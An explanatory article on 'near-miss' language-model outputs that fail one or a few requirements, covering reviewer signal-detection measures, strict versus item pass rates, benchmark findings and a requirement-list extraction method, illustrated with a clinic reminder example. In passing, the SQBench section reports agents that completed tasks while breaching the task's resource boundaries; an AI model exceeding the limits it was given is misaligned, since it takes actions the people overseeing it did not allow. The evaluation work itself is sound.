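# Near-miss outputs: why models and human reviewers overlook them, and how to catch them

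## What a near miss is and how checking is scored

A near miss is an output from a large language model that meets most of its requirements and fails one or a few. A requirement is a single condition the output must meet, stated so that a reviewer can judge whether it was met. A summary that leaves out one of the points the client asked for is a near miss, and so is a budget with one wrong figure. Such failures are common. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 tasks built around long documents. The model met 76% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 23% of the tasks.

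A person, a second language model or an ordinary program has to catch these failures before anybody relies on the output. For a person, at least, this is hard largely because nearly everything on the page is right. In *EverydayBench*, a test of AI agents on everyday jobs such as trip planning, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that outputs "may appear complete" while important parts of the request remain undone.

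### A reminder with ten requirements

Suppose a clinic asks a model to write an appointment reminder that meets ten requirements. The reminder must be at most 80 words long, give the date as 2026-12-14, include the instructions "no food for 8 hours before" and "bring your medication list", and not mention the diagnosis. The other five requirements cover ordinary details such as the time and the clinic's phone number.

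The model writes three drafts. Draft A omits the medication list. Draft B gives the date as "14 December 2026". Draft C tells the patient to go without food for 6 hours. Each draft meets the other nine of the ten requirements.

Each draft meets nine of its ten requirements, so on a strict reading all three fail. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each requirement as 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it does not, then multiplies the scores together, so one missed requirement makes the total zero. The rule is harsh, but it fits the clinic's situation fairly well. A patient who follows draft C may eat seven hours before the appointment, and the nine correct details don't prevent that.

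"Near" refers to how many requirements an output fails, not how serious the consequences are. Draft B probably harms no patient, though it could break software that reads the date out of the message. Draft C could make somebody miss the appointment. There is no agreed limit on how many failures count as "a few". Zhong and colleagues single out tasks that fail exactly one requirement, while Jin and colleagues, using the same benchmark, include tasks that fail up to three or even five. Tasks in that benchmark have 16.6 requirements on average and as many as 114. A count of near misses means little without the cutoff, because five failures out of 114 requirements is a near miss by any standard, but five out of 16 is nearly a third of the list.

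A wholesale failure, unlike a near miss, misses the point of the task. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), a study of how researchers judge AI answers about scientific papers, gives an example. When asked how a team reconciled differences between its real-world and simulation data, the system discussed how to make simulations more faithful. That reply may read as smoothly as draft C, but correcting one line will not fix it.

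"Near miss" has two other uses that can cause confusion. In accident safety, it means an event in which something goes wrong and could have caused injury or damage, but happened not to. Draft C, by contrast, has already failed, although it looks fine. In AI research, *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) uses the term for a wrong answer when the model picks the right option on the same question in multiple-choice form, in at least three of four orderings of the options. This use concerns what the model almost answered and doesn't involve a list of requirements.

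### Four kinds of near miss

Draft A omits something required. Draft B has the wrong form, because the date is correct but in the wrong notation. Draft C has a wrong value. The remaining kind of error is an unrequested addition, such as opening the clinic's draft with "your diabetes check-up" when the requirements rule out any mention of the diagnosis. An addition counts only if it breaks a requirement, so a friendly closing line is harmless if the draft stays within 80 words.

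Huang and colleagues record all four kinds in recent models' work. When asked for wage figures for three AI-related jobs, GPT-6.1 Sol found that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts software developers together with quality-assurance analysts and testers, but left this out of its table and summary. GPT-5.6 Luna said the 2027 CVPR conference would be in Nashville but cited a page that lists Seattle. Qwen3.7-Plus delivered a file without a field that the format requires. Claude Opus 5.5, asked for newsletter tactics with sources for a bookstore, proposed a referral program with rewards ranging from a shoutout to store credit, but the page it cited supports only the shoutout.

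The file with the missing field is both an omission and a breach of format, so the kinds of near miss can overlap. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*, coders applied both labels when an answer was incomplete and incorrect, which seems sensible.

Software engineers distinguished missing elements from incorrect ones well before language models. Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2005) gives "missing or incorrect" as an attribute of a program defect. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead puts omitting a required element and including a prohibited one into a single class. For reviewers, these two errors are better kept separate because finding them requires working in opposite directions. To find an omission, the reviewer starts from the list of requirements and looks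 for each one in the text. To find an addition, the reviewer starts from the text and checks what in the request or the sources allows each statement.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as a search for cues and requires that the relevant cues be accessible and observable. An omission like the one in Draft A leaves no such cue in the text. Every sentence in the draft is true and properly written, and the only evidence of the fault is an entry on the clinic's list. A reader can at least see and question a wrong value such as "6 hours", though it too looks plausible without the right number at hand.

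### Counting a reviewer's hits and false alarms

Suppose the clinic's model produces 1,000 reminders, and 50 of them are near misses. The prevalence, meaning the share of reviewed outputs that contain an error, is 5%. A reviewer reads each reminder and either flags or accepts it.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | about 28 | about 922 | 950 |
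| Total | about 58 | about 942 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, H, is the share of real errors that the reviewer flags, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags, here about 28 of 950, or 0.03.

Two other shares matter to whoever uses the result, and people easily confuse them with H and F. Of the 942 accepted reminders, 20, or about 2%, are still faulty. Of the 58 flags, about 28 are false, so a colleague who follows them up will find nothing wrong roughly half the time. This happens even with a false alarm rate of only 3%, because correct outputs outnumber near misses nineteen to one. Flagging a small share of the correct outputs therefore produces about as many flags as catching most of the near misses.

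These shares therefore depend on prevalence as well as on the reviewer. If H and F stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 reminders are faulty, the reviewer catches 6 and raises about 30 false alarms, so five flags in six are false. With 200 faulty reminders, only one flag in six is false, but about 9% of the accepted reminders contain an error. In practice, H and F also change with prevalence, because people tend to require more evidence before flagging when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this tendency in visual search.

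Overall accuracy is nearly useless at this prevalence. The reviewer made the right decision on 952 of 1,000 reminders, about 95%, but accepting the whole batch unread would have been right on 950.

### Separating skill from readiness to flag

A detection rate of 0.60 could come from a reviewer who struggles to tell faulty reminders from good ones, or from one who notices many faults but flags a reminder only when nearly certain. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to measure the ability to spot faults separately from the willingness to flag them. The usual tool is signal detection theory, which grew out of statistics and perception research in the early 1950s. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list industrial inspection among its uses, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*,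 apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

The theory starts from the idea that every output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Correct outputs give little on average, though a few look odd. Near misses give more on average, though some look clean. Plotted by strength of evidence, the two groups form two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer flags whatever lies above some threshold. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between those centers. The formulas need only H and F:

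d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the center. Half the area lies left of the center, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is −1.64. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV. The same change in a proportion moves z more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A fall in the false alarm rate from 0.03 to 0.01 lowers z by 0.45, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.50 lowers it by only 0.05.

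The subtraction works because the threshold cancels out. Suppose the correct outputs are centered at 0, the near misses are centered at d′, and the threshold is at k, all in standard deviations. F is the share of correct outputs above the threshold, so z(F) = −k. H is the share of near misses above it, so z(H) = d′ − k. The difference, z(H) − z(F), is d′. The negative of their average is k − d′/2, the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two centers.

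For the clinic's reviewer, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.03) is −1.88, so d′ ≈ 2.13 and c ≈ 0.81. The curves are therefore a little over two standard deviations apart, whereas a d′ of 0 would mean that the reviewer could not tell faulty reminders from good ones. The positive c means that the reviewer is cautious and needs a fair amount of evidence before flagging a reminder.

Suppose the same reviewer flags more readily, moving the threshold to the midpoint while d′ stays the same. H rises to about 0.86 and F to about 0.14. The reviewer now catches 43 of the 50 near misses, and the share of faulty reminders among those accepted falls from about 2% to 0.9%. But false alarms rise from 28 to 136, so about three in four flags are false. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how the burden of second looks compares with the harm from wrong fasting instructions. Telling reviewers to "be more careful"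 may only shift the threshold in this way. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the clinic has to raise d′, for instance by making the faults easier to see.

Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from industry where the distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters in practice. Quality-control inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion changes. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the cause were lower sensitivity.

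Percent correct does not separate the two measures, even when half the items are faulty. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two hypothetical people in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. One has H = 0.84 and F = 0.16, and the other has H = 0.98 and F = 0.50. The first is right 84% of the time and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0, and they differ only in how readily they answer "old". *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes the same criticism of studies of people who work with AI advice, because measures of accuracy and agreement do not show whether the system's design has shifted the user's threshold.

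### Where the numbers can mislead

A test of a reviewer needs correct outputs as well as faulty ones. If every output is a near miss, a reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect detection rate. Wixted calls testing with only one type of item a surprisingly common mistake.

Comparing studies also requires checking which sign convention each one uses for c. With the minus sign in the formula, a higher c means fewer flags. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave the minus sign out, which makes a higher c mean more flags. Wixted's formula and tables for c omit it.

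The formulas don't work for rates of exactly 0 or 1, because z is infinite there. A program that wrongly flags none of 950 correct reminders has F = 0 and no usable z(F). The most common fix replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of items, correct or faulty, that the rate is based on. The program's F becomes 0.5/950 ≈ 0.0005. The value of d′ then depends partly on the size of the test, so it deserves little weight when n is small.

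d′ is independent of the criterion only if both bell curves are normal and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal widths as particularly suspect. Near misses give some reason to doubt the equal widths too, because the evidence probably varies more across a batch that mixes glaring errors with silent omissions than across a batch of correct outputs. Reporting H and F alongside d′ and c is safer, because readers can then see what the reviewer actually did.

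Finally, the rates mean different things for whole outputs and for single requirements. Suppose a reviewer judges the clinic's ten requirements one at a time and wrongly flags 3% of those that a reminder meets. If these mistakes are independent, the probability that a fully correct reminder gets no false flags is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. The other 26% of correct reminders get at least one false flag, nearly nine times the rate for a single requirement.

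## How often outputs fail by a small margin

A model can meet nearly all of its requirements and still get a large share of its outputs wrong. If an output has 20 requirements and the model meets each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). About one output in three is then faulty, and about four in five of those fail only one requirement. To get 90% of such outputs fully right, the model would have to meet each requirement 99.5% of the time.

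The 98% in this example is the item pass rate, the share of single requirements that the outputs meet. The 67% is the strict pass rate, the share of outputs that meet every requirement. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, gives formulas for both kinds of score. Leaving aside repeated attempts, let v be 1 if output i meets requirement j and 0 if it does not, let kᵢ be the number of requirements for output i, and let n be the number of outputs:

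strict pass rate = (number of outputs for which Σⱼ vᵢⱼ = kᵢ) / n

average score per output = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ vᵢⱼ

The second formula weights every output equally, whereas the item pass rate pools all the requirements, so outputs with more requirements count for more. On CL-Bench, the set of long-document tasks from the previous section, GPT-5.1 has a pooled rate of 76.01% but a per-task average of 71.87%, because it met a larger share of the requirements on tasks that had more of them.

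### Testing whether most failures are near misses

Over three runs of CL-Bench, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had an average strict pass rate of 22.55% and an item pass rate of 76.01%. If failures were independent, a task of average length (16.64 requirements) would have about a 1% chance of passing (0.7601^16.64). The real rate is more than 20 times higher, so failures must cluster, with the model meeting every requirement on some tasks and missing several on others.

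The two rates alone can't establish that most failures are near misses, though Zhong and colleagues conclude this from the gap between them. The rates would be the same if 57% of all tasks missed exactly one requirement and 21% missed every requirement, or if every failed task missed about five. To tell these cases apart, we need to know how many failed tasks missed one requirement, how many missed two, and so on.

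Zhong and colleagues report that 281 of the 1,899 tasks failed by one requirement. That is roughly a fifth of the failures, since about 1,471 tasks failed. The model missed about 7,580 of the 31,592 requirements in all, so the average failed task missed about five of roughly 17 requirements. Without the 281 single misses, the average rises to about six.

So the statement is wrong if a near miss means one failed requirement. It may well be right if a near miss can have up to five, which is one of the definitions Jin and colleagues use for the same benchmark, because a few very bad tasks could be pulling the average up. Either way, a reviewer who finds one fault in a failed CL-Bench answer should keep reading, because there are usually more.

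In 75.3% of the 281 single misses, the missed requirement was a local rule of form or procedure, which Zhong and colleagues call a specification. In one of their examples, the document supplied with the task requires an event log to carry the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if a reserved event number is skipped. A model that notices the gap but labels it "missing_id" breaks this rule.

Much of that 75.3% is because local rules are so common in CL-Bench. A language model and a rule-based program each classified all the requirements, and a classification counted only if they agreed. They classified 55.4% as local rules and 22.6% as content, and the rest were left as ambiguous. GPT-5.1 met local rules slightly more often than content requirements (76.7% against 73.4%), but a missed local rule seems more likely to be the only failure in an output. A likely reason is that misreading a fact causes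 errors in everything that depends on it, while forgetting a label leaves the rest of the output intact.

GPT-5.1 met 80.1% of the local rules that exclude or forbid something, but only 65.9% of those that demand complete coverage and 68.4% of those about order. The strict pass rate rose to 28.14% when the model wrote out the local rules before answering, then checked its draft against them and repaired it.

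To confirm that the one missed requirement was the sole cause of failure in each of the 281 tasks, Zhong and colleagues deleted it from the scoring list, then had the model answer again and the judge rescore. After three runs, 99% of the tasks passed. They don't say whether a task had to pass all three runs or only one, which would be much easier. Still, the result makes it unlikely that many of these tasks had other serious faults that the first scoring missed.

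### Failures to act and failures to refrain

CL-Bench tests answers to questions about documents, but a larger count of failures comes from coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *EverydayBench*) gave 12 models 60 coding jobs three times each, with rules placed in several sources that an agent reads, such as project files, tool descriptions and the user's messages. Of 37,616 pass-or-fail verdicts on single rules, 8,440 were failures.

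The team sorted these failures by the type of rule the agent broke. An agent can break a rule that requires an action or sets a minimum only by falling short, and a prohibition or maximum only by overstepping.

| What the rule does | Verdicts | Failures | Share of all failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires an action or sets a minimum | 27,306 | 6,507 | 77.1% | 23.8% |
| Forbids an action or sets a maximum | 8,443 | 1,758 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
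| States a preference or permission | 1,867 | 175 | 2.1% | 9.4% |

Huang and colleagues point out in *Harness-IF* that the jobs contained more than three times as many demands as prohibitions, and that the two kinds of rule failed at similar rates. The 77.1% therefore doesn't prove that models mostly forget things. With equal numbers of demands and prohibitions, shortfalls would make up about 53% of the failures on these two kinds of rule.

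Even the remaining three-point difference is uncertain. A model judge took part in about 87% of the verdicts, and when a second model re-judged a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62% of the 116 comparable verdicts.

Shortfalls also include more than omissions. An agent that writes a required summary in the wrong format has fallen short, even though it didn't omit the summary.

The raw share is still useful to reviewers, whatever its cause. If most of the rules for a job are demands, most of the failures will be shortfalls, and reviewers who search only for forbidden or surplus material will miss them.

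*Harness-IF* also gives a reason to distrust a high item pass rate. A model may satisfy a rule only because it would have behaved that way without it. To estimate this effect, the team labeled rules that go against models' usual behavior, in part by running jobs without the rule. All 12 models did worse on those rules, scoring on average 5.8 points below their overall scores. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, fell from 85.9% to 78.6%. A clinic that wants dates in an unusual notation should therefore expect a model to fail that requirement more often than its average failure rate.

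### Adding requirements one at a time

Tasks with many requirements tend to differ from tasks with few in other ways too, so CL-Bench can't isolate the effect of the number of requirements. Vasileva (2026) varied that number directly in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asking 15 models for short texts under 1 to 12 simultaneous constraints, drawn from 36 types. A prompt might ask for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" and with no word longer than eight letters. Ordinary code scored every constraint, though it had a few loopholes, such as accepting empty code blocks.

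Across all models, each added constraint cut the item pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. It fell from around 72% with one constraint to 41% with eight. The strict pass rate at eight was 5.7%. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Item pass rate, 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Strict pass rate first below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
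| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Adding constraints to a prompt makes each one harder to meet and also creates more chances to fail. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints when prompts had only one, but 80.2% when they had eight. If failures were independent, a rate of 98.4% would mean passing about 88% of eight-constraint prompts, while a rate of 80.2% would mean passing 17%.

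As more constraints are added, models quickly get worse at meeting those they have to track through the whole text, such as a permitted range of word lengths. They get worse much more slowly at including a required word.

Vasileva also checked whether constraints fail together by measuring the correlation between failures for each pair of constraints, separately for each model and with the number of constraints held fixed. The average correlation was 0.067, where 0 means the failures are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The constraints that did tend to fail together mostly depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a wrong number of sentences can break both a sentence count and an acrostic built from the first letters of the sentences.

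This looks like the opposite of the clustering on CL-Bench. The difference probably arises because Vasileva's constraints are mostly unrelated demands on a short text, while the requirements of a CL-Bench task all depend on understanding the same document.

Even here, independence is only an approximation. Raising the pooled rate of 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the observed 5.7%. This is partly because the strong models produce most of the full passes while the weak ones lower the average. Prompts also seem to differ in difficulty. Claude 4.7 Opus met 80.2% of constraints on prompts with five, which would give a strict pass rate of 33% under independence, but it passed at least half of those prompts. Strict pass rates estimated by multiplication are therefore likely to be too low.

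The gap between a model's two rates also helps indicate what kind of failures a reviewer will face. Over the whole test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B had similar item pass rates, 42.1% and 46.4%, but Gemini passed 39.4% of the prompts in full and Llama only 12.4%. Gemini tended to get everything right or fail badly, while Llama spread its failures over many more outputs. Llama's outputs are therefore harder to check, even though its item pass rate is higher.

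### Asking for the same thing in other words

All these figures measure how a model does on one version of each request. In practice, people phrase the same request differently, and they may later change a detail such as the word limit. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such changes in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*. They started with IFEval, a widely used set of 541 prompts with requirements that code can check, and added nine variants of each prompt: three rewordings, three with an extra instruction that did not conflict with the original ones, and three with a changed constraint or task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words".

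GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten prompts in a family only 78.4% of the time. Smaller models' scores fell much further, with Qwen3-0.6B dropping from 58.0% to 22.2%.

Rewording alone accounts for only part of the fall to 78.4%. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for the changed constraints or tasks and 86.5% for the extra instructions.

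The fall also doesn't require the model to be especially sensitive to wording. A model that passed each prompt independently with a probability of 95.9% would pass ten in a row only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better because its failures cluster in certain families of prompts. Dong and colleagues do show sensitivity to wording in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made it fail many prompts.

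A reminder template that worked in one of the clinic's trials may still fail later. If staff will vary the request, the clinic should test several versions of it and count how often all of them succeed.

### Results on the newest models

Newer models do better than the ones in these studies, but they still often fail strict tests. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) posed 70 workplace questions about spreadsheets, with an average of about 11 requirements each. Google's Gemini 4 Argon met every requirement in 38.3% of attempts, 28 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 30.3%, and the median of 20 model configurations was 19.3%.

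These rates probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary office work, because the professionals who wrote the questions each started from a kind of job in which leading models had already failed them. The top score has a standard error of up to 5.8 points because there are only 70 questions.

Garre and colleagues describe familiar failures. On a question about a rent workbook, Muse Spark 1.3 left out three tenancies that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. These tenancies were listed on a separate sheet, where a filter hid one of them. In all four failed attempts that the team examined, the answer left out evidence that was in the file.

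On *EverydayBench*, Huang and colleagues' test of everyday jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of 77 tasks (54.55%). Across all 23 configurations, 32.30% of runs passed. These scores aren't comparable with those from *GDP.xlsx*, because the tasks and the rules for passing differ. *EverydayBench* accepts some imperfect outputs.

### Whether a near miss should earn credit

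The main argument for strict scoring is that people need the whole answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* states that a response with two of three required facts does not correctly answer the question. A list of tenancies with three missing may be worse than no list, because its owner will act on it.

Partial credit can also go to responses that do very little. In *GDP.xlsx*, by the team's own count, 263 of the 791 requirements take the form "if the response includes X, it should state Y" or "the response should avoid Z". An empty response satisfies these automatically, so it would meet a third of all the requirements, though it would pass no task under strict scoring.

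Checking only whether a task was completed can miss other requirements that matter just as much. *SQBench* (2026), which tests agents on production-style work, found 113 results that completed the task but failed the strict standard. The most common reason, in 92 of them, was that the agent breached the task's resource boundaries. In another case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the required market-research file with the right structure, but nobody could verify its sources. *SQBench* gave that result full marks for completion but cut its performance score to 0.20.

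Another argument for strict scoring is that splitting "give the date and time" into two requirements can change the item pass rate but not the strict pass rate. An evaluator can therefore raise the item pass rate by splitting the easy requirements more finely, without improving any output.

One objection to strict scoring is that it ignores how badly an output fails. Draft B, which has its date in the wrong notation, gets the same zero as a reminder for the wrong patient. If a model went from failing six requirements per task to failing one, its strict score would not change, although its outputs would be much quicker to repair. Strict scoring also makes tasks with more requirements harder to pass, so a pass rate of 40% on tasks with five requirements may reflect a weaker model than the same rate on tasks with 20.

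Under strict scoring, wrongly marking a single requirement as failed also fails the whole answer, as with the clinic's reviewer. If a judge made this mistake on just 1% of requirements, independently each time, it would fail about 15% of fully correct answers to tasks with CL-Bench's average number of requirements. Some of the failures in any strict score based on a model judge are probably due to such mistakes.

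Partial credit can also score each requirement by degrees. Vasileva's code gives about 0.96 to a text of 48 words when the target is 50. Such scores help in judging whether a model has understood a constraint, but are little help in judging whether the output is usable. For one type of constraint, outputs averaged 78.6% when scored by degrees, but only 28.4% passed.

Weighting by severity seems like a natural compromise. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes testing any set of weights by calculating how much of the score an output keeps if it fails a requirement essential to the task but meets all the others. The paper also advises checking whether points for formatting and other secondary matters can make up for the failure.

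Ordinary weights don't separate serious errors from minor ones well enough. *Harness-IF* records a weight of 3 for rules that an agent must follow, 2 for those it should follow and 1 for those it may follow, though its published scores don't use these weights. Suppose the clinic sorts its ten requirements into three musts, four shoulds and three mays, for a total of 20 points. Draft C, which tells the patient to fast for 6 hours instead of 8, breaks a must and still scores 17 points, or 85%. Draft B, which gets the date format wrong, scores 90% if that requirement is a should. The drafts are only five percentage points apart, even though draft C's error could get the procedure canceled and draft B's only makes the date untidy.

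*EverydayBench* deals with this by setting a minimum score for each part of the output. Its judge scores each part from 1 to 5, and a task passes only if the weighted total is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Draft C would just reach 85%, but it would fail the minimum if the fasting instruction were scored as a separate part. However, somebody has to decide in advance what the parts are, and an error in a small detail of a large part can still get through.

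It makes sense for the clinic to score strictly any requirement whose failure would make a reminder unusable, and to give partial credit for the others. The clinic should also record how many reminders fail one requirement, how many fail two and so on, because neither pass rate includes these counts, and they determine how much work the repairs will take.

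## Writing down the requirements before reading the output

Both pass rates presuppose a list of requirements, and so does any careful review, because an omission leaves no cue in the draft.

Language models struggle to notice omissions too. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then showed 14 models both versions and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an F1 score of 71.2%. (F1 combines the share of missing lines that the model named with the share of named lines that were missing.) When the team instead inserted foreign lines into poems, the three models it tested found them with F1 scores near 99.5%.

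Newer models probably do better. The models tested tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, as in a near miss, and their scores rose by 35.7% on average when a placeholder marked each gap. A list of requirements works much like those placeholders, because it gives the reviewer an entry to check for each thing that should be there. A reviewer without a list has less to check against than these models, which were given the full original.

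### Where the requirements are

The request itself may contain few of the requirements. Zhong and colleagues found that only 23.3% of the local rules in CL-Bench could be inferred from the request, while the other 76.7% required reading the supplied documents. Of all the rules, 95.5% could be traced to the task or its documents. The documents stated 71.6% outright and implied another 21.1% through a validation procedure or a required data structure. Another 2.8% came from examples and repeated conventions.

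The 76.7% partly reflects the benchmark's design. Experts filled its documents with invented or altered facts so that models could not rely on their training. *CL-bench* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of 1,000 sampled tasks without the documents. Staff who put everything in the request will have fewer hidden rules, but most offices have some manual or policy that nobody repeats in every request.

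In one task from Zhong and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1 had to plan the assembly of a machine part using a 12-step workflow and eight other documents. It chose the correct one of two conflicting torque values and kept a mandatory spin test that a colleague had suggested skipping, but it inserted an extra step, which pushed later steps out of their required positions. It also left out the extra torque that the workflow requires when a wrench is missing and the worker uses the next size up. The plan met only 10 of 19 requirements, too few for a near miss, but someone reading it without the workflow would have noticed little wrong.

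Some requirements aren't written in any document. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. The reviewer has to infer such requirements from the purpose of the output, and two careful reviewers may well infer different ones.

Suppose the clinic's request says only "Write an appointment reminder for Ana Ruiz, at most 80 words." The full list might look like this:

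| | The reminder must | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have at most 80 words | Request |
| 2 | Address Ana Ruiz by name | Request |
| 3 | Give the date as 2026-12-14 | Booking record; messaging guide for the notation |
| 4 | Give the time as 09:30 | Booking record |
| 5 | Give the clinic's street address | Clinic style sheet |
| 6 | Give the clinic's phone number | Clinic style sheet |
| 7 | Ask the patient to cancel at least a day ahead | Cancellation policy |
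| 8 | Include "no food for 8 hours before" | Preparation sheet |
| 9 | Include "bring your medication list" | Preparation sheet |
| 10 | Not mention the diagnosis | Privacy policy |

Two of the ten items come from the request. Draft A from the first section fails item 9, draft B fails item 3 and draft C fails item 8. The clinic might split item 3 into one item for the day and one for the notation, so that its records show whether a date was wrong or just badly formatted.

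### Having a model write and use the list

Zhong and colleagues built a method in which the model finds the requirements itself. It has four stages:

1. **Extract.** The model reads the request and the documents and lists the obligations that a valid answer must meet, usually 10 to 20 for a complex task, each with the passage or other signal it rests on. It does this twice, once from the task's own material and once with ten sample lists from other tasks, which show the right level of detail. The method then merges the two lists and removes duplicates.
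2. **Draft.** The model answers with the list in view. Where the list conflicts with the documents, the documents take precedence.
3. **Check.** In a separate call, the model marks each obligation as satisfied, partial or violated and gives a reason. To count an obligation as satisfied, it must quote or closely paraphrase the place in the draft that meets it. It also looks for obligations that the list missed.
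4. **Repair.** The model fixes the partial and violated obligations and leaves the rest of the draft alone.

The model never sees the benchmark's own scoring list. All three models that the team tested passed more tasks in full:

| Model | Direct answer | List, then answer | All four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22.55% | 26.09% | 28.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.14% | 18.38% | 22.31% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14.14% | 17.41% | 19.42% |

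The list alone produced more than 60% of the gain for GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-27B but only 36% for Gemini 3 Pro, so checking and repair mattered more for Gemini.

With GPT-5.1, the full method generated 91,600 tokens (word fragments) per task instead of 18,900, and took 132 seconds instead of 45. Stopping after the draft took only 55 seconds, so it may be the better choice for routine work.

A model judge scored all these answers, so three annotators compared 100 pairs in which the direct answer had failed and the four-stage answer had passed. Without knowing which was which, they confirmed the change in 92 cases, which is good evidence that most of the gains are real. They did not look at tasks that changed from pass to fail, so the audit can't show whether the judge missed any losses.

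### What produced the gain

Zhong and colleagues also ran twelve existing methods with GPT-5.1. Some retrieve or reorganize passages from the documents, some have the model reflect on its draft and revise it, and some verify the draft against criteria that the model wrote. Their strict pass rates ranged from 19.00% to 23.33%, so the best beat the direct answer by less than a percentage point. The team says the retrieval methods fall short because they look for passages relevant to the question, while a rule about labels or step order may be somewhere else.

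These twelve scores are probably less precise than they look. The paper describes three runs on all 1,899 tasks, but for eight of the methods, the overall rate and the rates for all four task families exactly match whole numbers of passes in a set of 300 tasks. If the team used a sample of that size, a score near 22% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the team could have missed a real improvement of three or four points.

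The result for Agentic Rubrics, one of the twelve, is also hard to reconcile with the team's account. In their implementation, it writes a private checklist from the task and documents before answering, which seems much like the first two stages above, yet it scored 20.33% against 26.09%. The wording and detail of the checklist may therefore matter a lot.

The team's variations on its own method help to show what matters:

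| Variant, with GPT-5.1 | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.55% |
| List from another task, then answer | 19.80% |
| List from another task, all four stages | 22.00% |
| Generic list, all four stages | 24.00% |
| List from the right documents but without sample lists, all four stages | 26.67% |
| Answer first, then list, check and repair | 23.67% |
| Critique without a list, at similar cost | 22.67% |
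| Majority vote, at similar cost | 24.12% |
| Full method | 28.14% |

Extra computation explains little of the gain, since critique without a list barely changed the result. The list also has to match the task, because GPT-5.1 did worse with a list from another task than with no list. Reusing an old checklist without rereading the documents is therefore risky.

In the answer-first variant, the model wrote the same kind of list, but after the draft. The item pass rate was 70.67%, below even the direct answer's 76.01%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a draft settles the structure of the answer, after which repairs can fix a label but not easily reorganize the whole. The clinic should therefore give the list to the model before it writes, as well as to the reviewer afterward.

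Vasileva found, by contrast, that planning before writing did not help models meet more constraints at once, but those prompts already stated every constraint, so the models had none to discover. Together, the two results suggest that an extracted list helps mainly by identifying rules in the documents that the model would otherwise have overlooked.

### Why most tasks still failed

The extracted lists covered 94.4% of the local rules the benchmark used to score answers. But GPT-5.1 failed nearly 72% of the tasks even with the full method.

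Part of the explanation is that the 94.4% figure includes partial coverage. Strong coverage, where the list has the same condition and required action as the scored rule, accounts for 62.5%, and partial coverage accounts for the other 31.9%. For example, if a rule requires the event log to carry the flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning", an entry that says only "log all sequence gaps" counts as partial coverage, even though a model could follow it perfectly and still fail the rule by omitting the flag.

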